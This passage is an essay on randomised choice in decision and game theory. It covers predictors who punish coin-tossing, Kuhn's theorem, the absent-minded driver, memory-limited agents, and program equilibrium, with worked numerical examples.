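In the Damascus case, the man is in trouble whatever he does. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a buyer who could walk away but doesn't. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

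Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses 25 cents on average. But a causal decision theorist takes the contents as fixed. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box is full, and the buyer must give at least one of them a probability of 0.5 or more of being full. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it.

The seller doesn't need to be nearly so accurate. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still calculates an expected profit of at least 5 cents, but he loses 5.5 cents on average.

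A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that otherwise he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the seller can predict the results of any randomising device the buyer has. If the buyer could toss a fair coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would pick a full box at least half the time and make at least 50 cents on average. A defender of causal decision theory can therefore say that rational agents always have access to such a coin, or are unpredictable without one. The disagreement is about whether a theory of rational choice may assume this.

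Oesterheld and Conitzer think a decision theory should advise even agents who are somewhat predictable, as most people are, and as a computer program is when its opponent can read the code. Giving the buyer a coin would not be enough either, because a causal decision theorist never strictly prefers to toss it. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically will follow the theory perfectly and still lose money to the seller on average. A defender of causal decision theory needs a further rule, such as a requirement that choices be ratifiable, to make the buyer use the coin.

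The seller can respond to that rule by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She can't predict how the coin will land, but she may be able to predict his decision to toss it as well as any other decision. Then no option is ratifiable. A buyer set on randomising expects empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar, while one set on refusing expects two full boxes and would rather buy. In another version, the seller watches for a coin toss and removes the money if she sees one. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so even a causal theorist avoids it, buys a box directly and loses as before. Joyce had also warned that someone could penalise randomising.

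A forum post, *Cheating Omega*, recommends bringing a quantum coin to Newcomb's problem and taking both boxes only if it lands tails twice in a row. The predictor's best guess is still that you will take one box, so you average $1,000,250. A reader replied that Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, had anticipated the trick. Nozick specified in an endnote that the predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone he expects to randomise.

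An opponent may well notice that someone is tossing coins and dislike it, as the critics of the New York judge did. That is a reason not to dismiss such predictors as unfair, even though one could defeat any method of choosing by punishing people for using it. The seller's rule is so damaging because it is abrupt, and even the slightest mixing empties both boxes. If her response changed smoothly with the buyer's probabilities, a fixed-point argument like Nash's would guarantee a ratifiable mixture. Suppose she makes two independent draws from his probabilities and leaves both boxes empty only if the draws differ. A buyer who refuses about 53 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks either box with equal probability, will find the $3 in his box one time in three. Buying and refusing are then both worth zero, so he has no reason to change.

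### What a device must hide

As in matching pennies, the probabilities can be public, but the result of the randomisation has to stay hidden from whoever fills the boxes or writes the appointment book until they can no longer change the contents or the appointment.

Randomising can still help when the host sometimes foresees the result. Suppose Plommer's host foresees the result of your draw with probability *c*, and otherwise makes his own independent draw. The 11/20 mixture then averages 55 − 49.5*c* dollars. Opening A outright gets you $10, because the host foresees that choice, so the mixture is better whenever *c* is below 10/11. A causal decision theorist can't take advantage of this. If *c* is 0.01, the mixture is worth about $54.50, but to a causal decision theorist each box on its own still looks worth $55. Any *c* above zero therefore makes the mixture unratifiable.

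A secret coin keeps a predictor from foreseeing an action only if the agent also follows the coin. Joyce points out that people can often ignore the result of a randomising device. If people with the lesion are more likely to follow through when the coin lands on "shoot", shooting is again evidence of the lesion, even though the coin is fair. Likewise, if a man in Damascus tosses a coin and then overrules it in ways that Death can foresee, Death can still use that to predict where he will go.

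Against a seller who punishes randomising, the agent also has to hide that it is using a randomising device. That is harder, because the decision to use the device usually comes from the predictable part of the agent. Randomising over whether to randomise doesn't solve the problem, since that also uses a device.

As Zollman argued about poker, the agent doesn't need to be ignorant of the result for its own sake. But a predictor who can examine the agent closely enough will find any result the agent already has, including one drawn in advance and stored. To be safe from such a predictor, the agent must draw after the prediction, from a source whose results the predictor can't work out beforehand.

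## Drawing once or at every decision

A player who acts several times in a game can randomise in two ways. She can draw a complete plan before play begins and follow it to the end, as a mixed strategy describes, or she can draw an action each time she has to act, as a behaviour strategy describes. A behaviour strategy gives a separate probability distribution over actions at each decision, and the draws are independent. Similarly, an agent with a random subroutine can call it once and store the result, or call it at every decision.

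Rapsch (2024) notes in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* that a single draw can correlate what a player does at one point with what she does at another. Independent draws can't produce that correlation by themselves. The two methods are equivalent, though, for a player who remembers all her earlier moves and what she knew when she made them.

### Kuhn's theorem

Suppose a poker player with a worthless hand can bluff or fold in the first round. If she bluffs and her opponent calls, she has the same choice in the second. A pure strategy specifies a choice for each round, even if she folds in the first, so she has four pure strategies. She draws one of them with the probabilities in the middle column.

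| Plan | Original mixed strategy | Rebuilt from the behaviour strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Bluff, then bluff** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Bluff, then fold** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Fold (would have bluffed later)** | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| **Fold (would have folded later)** | 0.40 | 0.15 |

In the equivalent behaviour strategy, she bluffs in the first round with probability 0.4, the total weight of the plans that begin with a bluff. Plans with a second bluff make up 0.3 of that 0.4, so she bluffs in the second round with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Using 0.5, the total weight of all plans that include a second-round bluff, would be wrong because some of that weight belongs to a plan that never reaches the second round.

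Multiplying the probabilities of the two rounds converts them back and gives the last column. The bottom two numbers differ from the ones she started with, but no opponent could tell, because she folds at once under both of those plans.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a conversion always exists if the player has perfect recall. An information set is a group of positions that a player can't tell apart. She has perfect recall if, for any two positions in the same information set, she passed through the same earlier information sets and took the same actions to reach them. The figure of 0.75 applies only after a player has bluffed, and she can use it because she remembers bluffing.

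*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the result to players who are unaware of some of their own options, as long as they take only actions they are aware of. If players could take an action without being aware of it, they could not remember it afterwards, and the equivalence would fail.

### A forgetful penalty taker

Suppose a penalty taker without perfect recall chooses left or right before the whistle, then chooses again just before kicking, after forgetting his first choice. The shot goes wide if the two choices differ. Otherwise, he scores unless the goalkeeper dives to the side he chose. This case is adapted from an example in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025).

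If he draws a whole plan beforehand, choosing "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability, he scores half the time whatever the goalkeeper does. If he flips a fair coin at each decision instead, his choices agree only half the time and he scores a quarter of the time. No other pair of probabilities for the two decisions guarantees him more.

But the goalkeeper can't hold him to a quarter. Whatever the goalkeeper's probability of diving left, the kicker can pick the less guarded side both times and score at least half his shots. In an equilibrium of a game like this, the most the kicker can guarantee himself must equal the least the goalkeeper can hold him to. So the game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies, although it does have one in mixed strategies, by Nash's theorem.

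*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) objects that mixed strategies assume the memory that a forgetful player lacks. A kicker who can remember drawing "left, left" can remember that he chose left. The paper therefore treats behaviour strategies as the standard choice for such players.

The objection has less force when the "player" is a team. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, credit John Isbell with interpreting the player as an organisation whose members share the same interests but act at different times. Two teammates who can't talk during play can still pick a joint plan at random beforehand, and each then has to remember only their own part.

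### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example works the other way, because drawing at every decision beats anything the player could draw beforehand. In Zollman's version, a philosophy professor drives home past two identical barns. If she turns after the second, she gets home, which is worth 3. If she turns after the first, she ends up hopelessly lost, which is worth 0. If she never turns, she loses her way but soon notices, which is worth 1. She is prone to get lost in thought, and when she sees a barn she can't tell whether she has already passed one. (The original has motorway exits, and getting home is worth 4.)

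Piccione and Rubinstein call a player absentminded if the player can reach the same information set twice in one play of the game. The player need not have forgotten anything. A driver, for example, may remember every junction clearly and still be unable to work out that the current one is the seventeenth.

The professor has two pure strategies. Turning whenever she sees a barn gives a payoff of 0, and always driving on gives 1. If she tosses a coin in her office to choose between them and sticks to the result, she either turns at the first barn or passes both, so she never gets home. Her average payoff equals the probability that she chooses to drive on, which is at most 1.

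Suppose she randomises at each barn instead, turning with probability *p*. She gets home with probability (1 − *p*)*p* and passes both barns with probability (1 − *p*)², so her expected payoff is

3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p* − 2*p*².

This reaches its maximum of 9/8 when *p* is 1/4, and she then gets home on three trips in sixteen. Zollman thinks this favours randomising but not really mixing, because neither pure strategy ever leads home, so no mixture of the two can either.

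The Bayesian argument against randomising still holds for the coin in the office, but it fails for the coin at the barn. Isbell proved in 1957 that for a single decision-maker, this can happen only with absentmindedness. When a player meets each information set at most once, her expected payoff changes at a constant rate as she moves probability from one action to another there. She can therefore move all of it to the best action without loss, and do the same at every other information set. The driver meets her information set twice, so *p* gets multiplied by 1 − *p*, and the highest point of the resulting curve can lie between the two pure strategies. (The penalty taker isn't absentminded. He needs to randomise only because a goalkeeper is trying to outguess him.)

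### What the driver should think at a barn

The professor plans to turn with probability one quarter at each barn, sets off and sees a barn. Over 16 trips with this plan, she would on average see the first barn 16 times and the second 12 times, so she gives probability 12/28, or 3/7, to this being the second. Turning for sure is then worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. Zollman concludes that she will abandon her plan, because 9/7 is more than the 9/8 she expected from it when she set off.

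That comparison is mistaken, because 9/8 was the value of the plan in the office. At the barn she has to value the plan again. If this is the first barn, the plan is still worth 9/8. If it is the second, she gets 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, which averages 3/2. Keeping to the plan is therefore worth

4/7 × 9/8 + 3/7 × 3/2 = 9/7,

exactly as much as turning. Driving past this barn and following the plan at any later one is also worth 9/7. She is indifferent, like any player in a mixed equilibrium, and gains nothing by turning. Piccione and Rubinstein find the same tie in their version, where turning and driving on are both worth 8/5.

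The plan is worth more at the barn than in the office, even though she knew all along that she would see a barn. This is because an average over barns counts the trips on which she reaches the second barn twice, and those are the better trips. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, use the example of someone who is just sitting in the car to make the point that, with absentmindedness, probabilities can change without any new information.

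A real gain appears only if she may revise both barns at once. Suppose she can adopt a new turning probability *r* for this barn and, if this is the first, for the next one too. By her present beliefs, that is worth

4/7 × (1 + *r* − 2*r*²) + 3/7 × (1 + 2*r*) = 1 + (10*r* − 8*r*²)/7.

The best choice is *r* = 5/8, worth about 1.45 compared with 1.29 for the old plan. But a driver who turned with probability 5/8 at every barn would average 0.84 a trip, less than if she never turned at all. The only plan she would never want to revise in this way is to turn with probability 1/2, which averages exactly 1 a trip.

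Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only what she does there. She can expect to reason the same way at the other junction, but she can coordinate the two choices only before she leaves. On this view, the plan to turn one time in four is as good at the barn as it was in the office. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar diagnosis by a different argument.

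Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes her mind at one junction should assume the change applies only there, when the next junction will look the same. They also describe a driver who can revise her turning probability both here and at the next junction. A program works out her turning probability at each junction, then gives her the option of replacing the program with another that applies a fixed probability from then on. If she believes she would have refused this option before, accepting it will sometimes maximise her expected payoff.

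But if she accepts as a matter of policy, she does so at the first junction, and her belief that she may be at the second is wrong. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern based a solution on the assumption that any review of the plan happens at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who reviews her plan and keeps it cannot conclude that she is at the first junction. They doubt that there is one correct answer, because the standard description of a game doesn't specify how much of her later behaviour a player can control. Aumann and colleagues' assumption seems right for an agent that can only call its random subroutine and act on the result, but less obviously right for one that can also change the probabilities the subroutine uses.

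Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, attributes the paradox to how the driver forms her beliefs. The figure of 3/7 comes from counting barns, but she could instead count trips, dividing the probability of each trip equally among the barns she sees on it. Piccione and Rubinstein find such beliefs reasonable but show that they can cost her money. Suppose a fair coin has determined whether the road has one barn or two, and the driver always passes them all. If she counts trips, she assigns each possibility a probability of one half whenever she sees a barn, so she will accept a bet that pays her $1.10 if there is one barn and costs her $1 if there are two. If somebody offers her the bet at every barn, she wins $1.10 on half her trips and loses $2 on the other half.

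None of these solutions helps a driver who has no way to randomise. If she plans to drive on, then at a barn she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning is worth 3/2 and driving on is worth 1. If she plans to turn, any barn she reaches must be the first, so she should drive on. Neither plan is stable, just as neither city was for the man in Damascus. She would have a stable plan if she had a random subroutine. Aumann and colleagues consider the version without randomisation uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the paradox in its strongest form, since it is "not at all obvious" that a decision-maker has random devices available.

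### Finding a good plan

Interest in forgetful agents has revived, partly for practical reasons. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, mention teams that can't communicate, AI systems that have to delete private data, and safety tests that work only if an AI agent can't tell them from real use. In all such problems the expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, such as 1 + *p* − 2*p*² for the driver. Conversely, maximising any polynomial over probabilities amounts to solving some forgetful agent's decision problem.

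Maximising the driver's polynomial takes one line of calculus, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that the problem is NP-hard even for a single player who is never absentminded. They show that reordering the actions turns some of these problems into equivalent ones that a computer can solve efficiently.

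Tewolde and colleagues settle for a plan that the agent can't improve by deviating once and following it everywhere else. Aumann and colleagues applied the same standard to the driver. Every optimal plan meets this standard, but so do some bad ones. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice. Going right both times is best, but a player who plans to go left both times can't do better by changing just one choice.

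On 61 test problems, a commercial solver that searches for the true optimum failed on all but the tiny ones. Tewolde and colleagues had more success with regret matching, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better so far. It usually reached a stable plan far faster than the standard gradient methods, and its plans were at least as good.

The driver would do better still with a memory. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure what a player gains from perfect recall and find that the gain has no general limit. Perfect recall would raise the professor's payoff from the 9/8 she gets by randomising to 3. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that players who know how many moves they have made can't be absentminded, so she would only need to remember whether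 she has passed a barn.

### Randomness in place of memory

Icard argues that the advantage is much more general, and that a randomising device can strictly benefit any agent with a finite memory, even one that otherwise reasons perfectly. In one of his examples, the driver from the empty crossing is on a road with 35 stop signs. Driving through a sign still costs her an expected 2 in fines, but wear on the car now builds up, so stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K*.

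| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| **Never stop** | 71.0 |
| **Always stop** | 28.1 |
| **Skip each sign with probability 0.1** | 27.4 |
| **Stop at 32 signs and skip 3** | 27.1 |

A driver who can keep count should skip any three signs. A driver with no memory of earlier signs has only two pure strategies, the first two in the table, and skipping at random does better than either. Each sign then multiplies the wear by 1.1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average wear is 1.09³⁵, or about 20.4. Expected fines add 7. Randomising saves about 0.7, compared with the 1.0 that a memory would save.

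Icard's second example comes from work by Hellman and Cover around 1970. A machine observes a coin that lands heads either 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, with both equally likely at the start, and must keep guessing which coin it is. The machine has two internal states, one for each guess, and no other memory. The best deterministic design starts by guessing 99, switches to 90 at the first tails and stays there. But even the 99 per cent coin eventually lands tails, so the machine's accuracy falls to 68 per cent after 100 flips, 57 per cent after 200 and barely above chance by 500.

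A small amount of randomness prevents this decline. The improved machine also switches its guess to 90 after tails, but after each subsequent heads it switches back to 99 with a probability of about one in thirty. With the 99 per cent coin, it leaves the correct guess on 1 per cent of flips and returns to it on about 3.3 per cent, so in the long run it is right 3.3/4.3, or 77 per cent, of the time. With the 90 per cent coin, it moves to the correct guess on 10 per cent of flips and leaves it on about 3 per cent, so it is again right 77 per cent of the time. The deterministic machine is more accurate for roughly the first sixty flips, so randomising helps only if the guessing goes on for long enough.

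A deterministic machine could also go back after a run of thirty heads, but it would need about thirty states to count them. The random draw replaces the counter, because a one-in-thirty chance takes thirty heads on average to come up. Choosing a deterministic two-state machine at random before the first flip would not help, since all such machines perform close to chance over 500 flips. Kuhn's theorem therefore fails for these machines, as it does for the driver. Both are absentminded in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, since heads may come up hundreds of times while the machine is in the same state, with nothing to distinguish one occasion from another.

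In Icard's example, a restaurant owner wants to know how many different people came in during the year but can't keep a list. One solution is to pick a formula at random once, at the start, that turns each customer's name into a number between 0 and 1, and to remember only the smallest number so far. With *n* different customers, the smallest number averages 1/(*n* + 1), so dividing 1 by it gives a rough estimate of *n*.

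Icard presents this as another case of the same phenomenon, but the owner is using a mixed strategy. A regular customer must get the same number on every visit, so the owner draws once and then follows a fixed procedure. An owner with a probability for every possible sequence of customers could choose one formula, without drawing at random, that did at least as well on average. The random draw gives the owner a good chance of a reasonable estimate whatever the sequence, even the most awkward one, so this case is more like Waldegrave's counters than the driver's coin.

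### Acting differently in the same situation

A driver who can't tell the barns apart can still turn at one and pass the other if she spins a pointer at each barn and turns when it lands in a marked quarter of the dial. She follows the same rule at both barns, but the pointer may land differently. A deterministic agent that receives nothing new couldn't do this, because it must do the same thing whenever it is in the same state with the same information.

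She has to make a new spin at each barn. If she spins once in her office and writes the result on her hand, she reads the same result at both barns, and her average is again at most 1. Writing down two results, one for each barn, doesn't help either, because she won't know which one to read.

The driver doesn't need secrecy, unlike a player in matching pennies or someone facing Death. She would still average 9/8 if someone else knew in advance where the pointer would land each time. She could do better if the results at the two barns depended on each other. Suppose the barns are an odd number of minutes apart and she turns whenever her watch shows an even minute. If she is equally likely to reach the first barn on an odd or an even minute, she gets home half the time and averages 3/2. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a related result by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who treats the driver as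 two independent agents, either of whom may come to a junction first. In one equilibrium of that game, one agent turns and the other drives on. With the professor's payoffs, this also averages 3/2, which the original driver can't reach without some aid like the watch.

To return different numbers at the two barns, a deterministic subroutine must store something that changes between calls. An agent with room to store that could instead have stored the fact that it had passed a barn. The same applies to the two-state guesser. Hellman and Cover count the machine's own states but not those of whatever produces the one-in-thirty event. If that were a deterministic generator inside the machine, its states would belong in the count, and they could use up the memory that randomising was supposed to save.

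## Agents as programs with random subroutines

A program that calls a random-number function can act differently each time it runs, although its code stays the same. This suggests a simple way for a mixed strategy to describe a real agent. One can reconstruct the argument from five premises:

- The agent chooses by running a process, such as a computer program.
- The process can call a subroutine whose result the other players cannot foresee.
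- That result is independent of anything the other players use to choose.
- The agent acts on the result.
- The process affects payoffs only through the distribution of actions it produces.

If all five are true, the agent's probabilities are a fact about how it works, and the usual formula for expected payoffs applies to it.

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) give a formal model close to this picture. Each player chooses a machine, which receives the player's private information and an endless string of random bits, like the results of coin tosses. These two inputs together determine the machine's action, just as Paul's number from one to eight determined his choice in le Her.

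In practice, random bits may be predictable or take many resources to generate, and an agent may not act on them. Even when the bits are perfect and the agent always acts on them, the argument can fail because the other three premises may be false.

### Two ways to play each throw a third of the time

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice. He could send Uniform-bot, which randomises internally and makes each throw with probability one third. Or he could pick at random among Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, each of which always makes the same throw. Either way, Alice faces each throw with probability one third.

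Suppose Alice can analyse the robot before she plays, by reading its code or running a copy. Kovařík and colleagues call this mixed-strategy simulation if she learns only the robot's probabilities, and pure-strategy simulation if she also learns the result of its draw. The table gives her average payoff when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Alice learns | Bob sends Uniform-bot | Bob picks one of the fixed robots |
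|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **The robot's probabilities** | 0 | 1 |
| **The robot's actual throw** | 1 | 1 |

If Alice learns only the probabilities, she knows exactly what Rock-bot will do but nothing useful about Uniform-bot. The distribution of Bob's throws is the same in both columns, so the payoffs must also depend on whether the draw happens inside the robot or before Bob sends it.

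### The robot that cooperates 83.5 per cent of the time

An internal draw protects Bob at rock-paper-scissors, but it can hurt him when he wants Alice to trust him. In the trust game of Kovařík and colleagues, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment that will earn a $40,000 profit. If she lends the money, the robot can cooperate by splitting the profit or defect by keeping her money. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

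| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't analyse the robot, Bob never loses by sending one that defects, so she walks out and both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to learn what the robot will do. The game then has an equilibrium in which Bob sends a cooperating robot 98 per cent of the time and a defecting one otherwise. Alice pays for the analysis 80 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts the robot without checking. On average, she gets $17,600 and he gets $20,000.

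This equilibrium disappears if the robot can randomise and Alice learns only its probabilities. If the robot cooperates with probability *c*, trusting it earns Alice an average of 20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) thousand dollars, which is positive whenever *c* is above 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. Bob can send a robot that cooperates 83.5 per cent of the time. Once Alice has paid for the analysis, she will trust this robot, because trusting it earns her $200 on average and walking out earns her nothing. Bob averages $33,200, compared with $20,000 from a robot that always cooperates.

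But $200 doesn't cover the $2,000 that Alice spent. She would break even only if the robot cooperated at least 85 per cent of the time, and Bob has no reason to make it cooperate that often. So she doesn't pay for the analysis, and without it she walks out. If Bob's robots had no random subroutine, the probabilities would reveal the action, and the profitable equilibrium would return.

The two kinds of randomness lead to different payoffs even when Bob cooperates equally often. Suppose he cooperates 98 per cent of the time, and Alice always pays to learn the robot's probabilities. If he picks between two fixed robots, she walks away from the defecting one, so she averages $17,600 and he averages $19,600. If he sends a single robot that defects with probability 0.02, she trusts it every time. She then averages $15,600 and he averages $21,600.

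Alice can do better if she has a safer option. Suppose she can also trust the robot only partly. If it then cooperates, she and Bob each earn $10,000. If it defects, she loses $25,000 and Bob earns the same amount. The robot can't tell how far she has trusted it. Alice now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2 per cent of the time, so in the resulting equilibrium Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates at about that rate, but 8 per cent of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes pays for the analysis and otherwise trusts the robot partly without it. She averages about $3,400 and he about $17,200.

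An unforeseeable draw can also make cooperation possible. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that after cooperating, Bob must keep his share in a password-protected account. If Alice could foresee his robot's draws, she would know the password and could take the money, so Bob would not cooperate. If she could learn only the robot's probabilities, a randomly generated password would be safe.

A theorist can therefore safely assume that only the distribution of actions matters, provided nobody can examine the agent before acting. If somebody can, the theorist needs two sets of probabilities, one for which robot Bob sends and one for what each robot does.

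Alice always reads the robot's probabilities correctly, but real readers make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs for a repeated game and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, but the models were significantly less accurate on programs that randomise. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, since the correct answers came from running the programs. A program that defects at random one round in twenty will cooperate for all ten rounds about 60 per cent of the time, and a reader can't tell from its code whether it will do so on a particular run.

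### Copies with the same seed

Computers often get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which uses fixed rules to turn a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. Two copies of a program that start from the same seed will therefore draw the same numbers. If these copies play matching pennies, each shows heads half the time, but their coins always match, so Even wins every round. With independent seeds, the same two copies would match only half the time, and Even's winnings would average zero. Halpern and Pass rule out shared randomness in their model by giving every machine its own random string.

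Describing the two copies correctly requires a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of actions. Here heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability one half, and the other two combinations have probability zero.

Aumann's correlated equilibrium extends the idea of equilibrium to joint distributions. Imagine a device that draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Write *π*(*a*, *s*) for the probability that the device tells player *i* to play *a* and the others to play *s*. Then for every player *i*, every instruction *a* and every alternative *b*,

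Σₛ *π*(*a*, *s*) [*uᵢ*(*a*, *s*) − *uᵢ*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ 0.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, and its joint distribution is the product of the players' separate distributions. Other correlated equilibria can produce outcomes that independent draws cannot.

Suppose two delivery robots meet at a bridge with room for one. Each can wait or go, with these payoffs:

| | Second robot waits | Second robot goes |
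|---|---|---|
| **First robot waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First robot goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If each robot independently waits with probability two thirds, waiting and going both have an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the robots crash one time in nine.

Suppose a device picks one of the three combinations without a crash, each with probability one third. A robot told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go. Waiting is then worth 4 and going is worth 3.5, so it should wait. A robot told to go knows that the other will wait, so going is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6, and it should go. Each robot averages 5.

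Each robot waits two thirds of the time in both cases, so its mixed strategy does not change. The crashes and the lower payoff occur only because the robots draw independently.

Correlated draws don't always form a correlated equilibrium. In matching pennies, write HT for the probability that the device tells Even to play heads and Odd to play tails, and similarly for the other pairs. Even will obey an instruction to play heads only if HH ≥ HT, and an instruction to play tails only if TT ≥ TH. Odd, who wants the coins to differ, will obey "heads" only if TH ≥ HH and "tails" only if HT ≥ TT. Together these conditions give

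HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH,

so all four probabilities must be one quarter. Independent fair flips are the game's only correlated equilibrium, and the owner of the program playing Odd has every reason to change its seed.

### Programs that read other programs

A program can also call subroutines that don't involve chance, including the opponent's program. Such an agent chooses by running a process, as the argument requires, but its probabilities may depend on its opponent.

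Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The term "program equilibrium" means a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Here is a version with convenient numbers:

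| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

One program checks whether the opponent's program is identical to it, cooperates if so, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

This solution doesn't involve randomness, but Tennenholtz's general theorem does. It covers any set of average payoffs that the players could reach by mixing independently, as long as no player gets less than the minimum to which the others could hold them. Programs can reach all of these payoffs in equilibrium by comparing their texts and punishing any player whose program is different. The punishment may have to be a mixed strategy. In Tennenholtz's programming language, a program ends with an instruction such as DO(0.5, 0.5), which lists the probabilities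 of the actions. The program therefore outputs the mixed strategy itself, and something else has to select the action at random.

Checking for identical text is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both defect. It seems more natural for a program to run the opponent's program and copy whatever it does. But if both players submit such a program, the programs call each other forever. Tennenholtz avoids this by not allowing programs to contain loops.

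### Why a small random step ends the calls

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld introduced another solution. His program cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, gives the program in a few lines of Python with just two calls, one to a random-number function and one to the opponent.

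When two such programs play each other, each run has a probability ε of stopping the chain. The chain has more than *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so it ends with probability one. Its average length is 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten runs, and about one chain in 200 has more than fifty. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the program that called it cooperates too, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate, however small ε is.

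The probability ε of the random step must be small enough to leave a threat of punishment. In the table above, a player gains 1 by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the other player does. But cooperating with Oesterheld's program raises the chance that it cooperates by 1 − ε, which is worth 3(1 − ε) to the opponent. Cooperating is therefore a best response as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, or ε is at most 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit.

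A very small ε means very long chains. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), both speakers agree that there is something wasteful about two programs going back and forth without learning anything.

The program must make a new draw at every call. If all the calls used the same seed, they would all get the same result, and the chain would either stop at once or continue forever. A player can't make the draw before submitting a program either. Suppose each player submits, with probability 0.1, a program that always cooperates, and otherwise submits one that always runs its opponent. Both will submit the second kind 81 per cent of the time, and those programs will call each other forever.

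In the prisoner's dilemma, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability one against a copy of itself and with probability ε against a program that always defects, so no single mixed strategy describes it. A full description must give the rule that links its probability of cooperating to its opponent. The random subroutine explains only the ε in that rule.

### Shared and private random numbers

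With three players, the same method can fail. A program that simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε each starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is 1.8 when ε is 0.1. Each new run can start more, so the number of runs tends to grow and the process may never end.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs with some of the first numbers removed, which lowers their counts. The chain of simulations can't be longer than the original count, so every branch ends. A program also can't distinguish a real choice from one made inside another program's simulation.

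With shared random numbers, these programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit that player to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's identical programs can. Correlation therefore helps here, although the subroutine argument assumes there is none.

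In this model, the programs are deterministic and take random numbers as input. Whoever runs a program supplies these numbers and can choose them to make it behave as it would at an earlier step. Calling the randomness part of the agent is therefore misleading, because the agent contains a rule for using random numbers, which may come from someone else.

Each program also receives a private random sequence. If a simulated program reads its private sequence, the program simulating it receives a special symbol instead of an action and can punish it in response. Two programs with the same distribution of actions can therefore get different payoffs if only one of them uses its private sequence to choose an action.

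### Cooperation without a random subroutine

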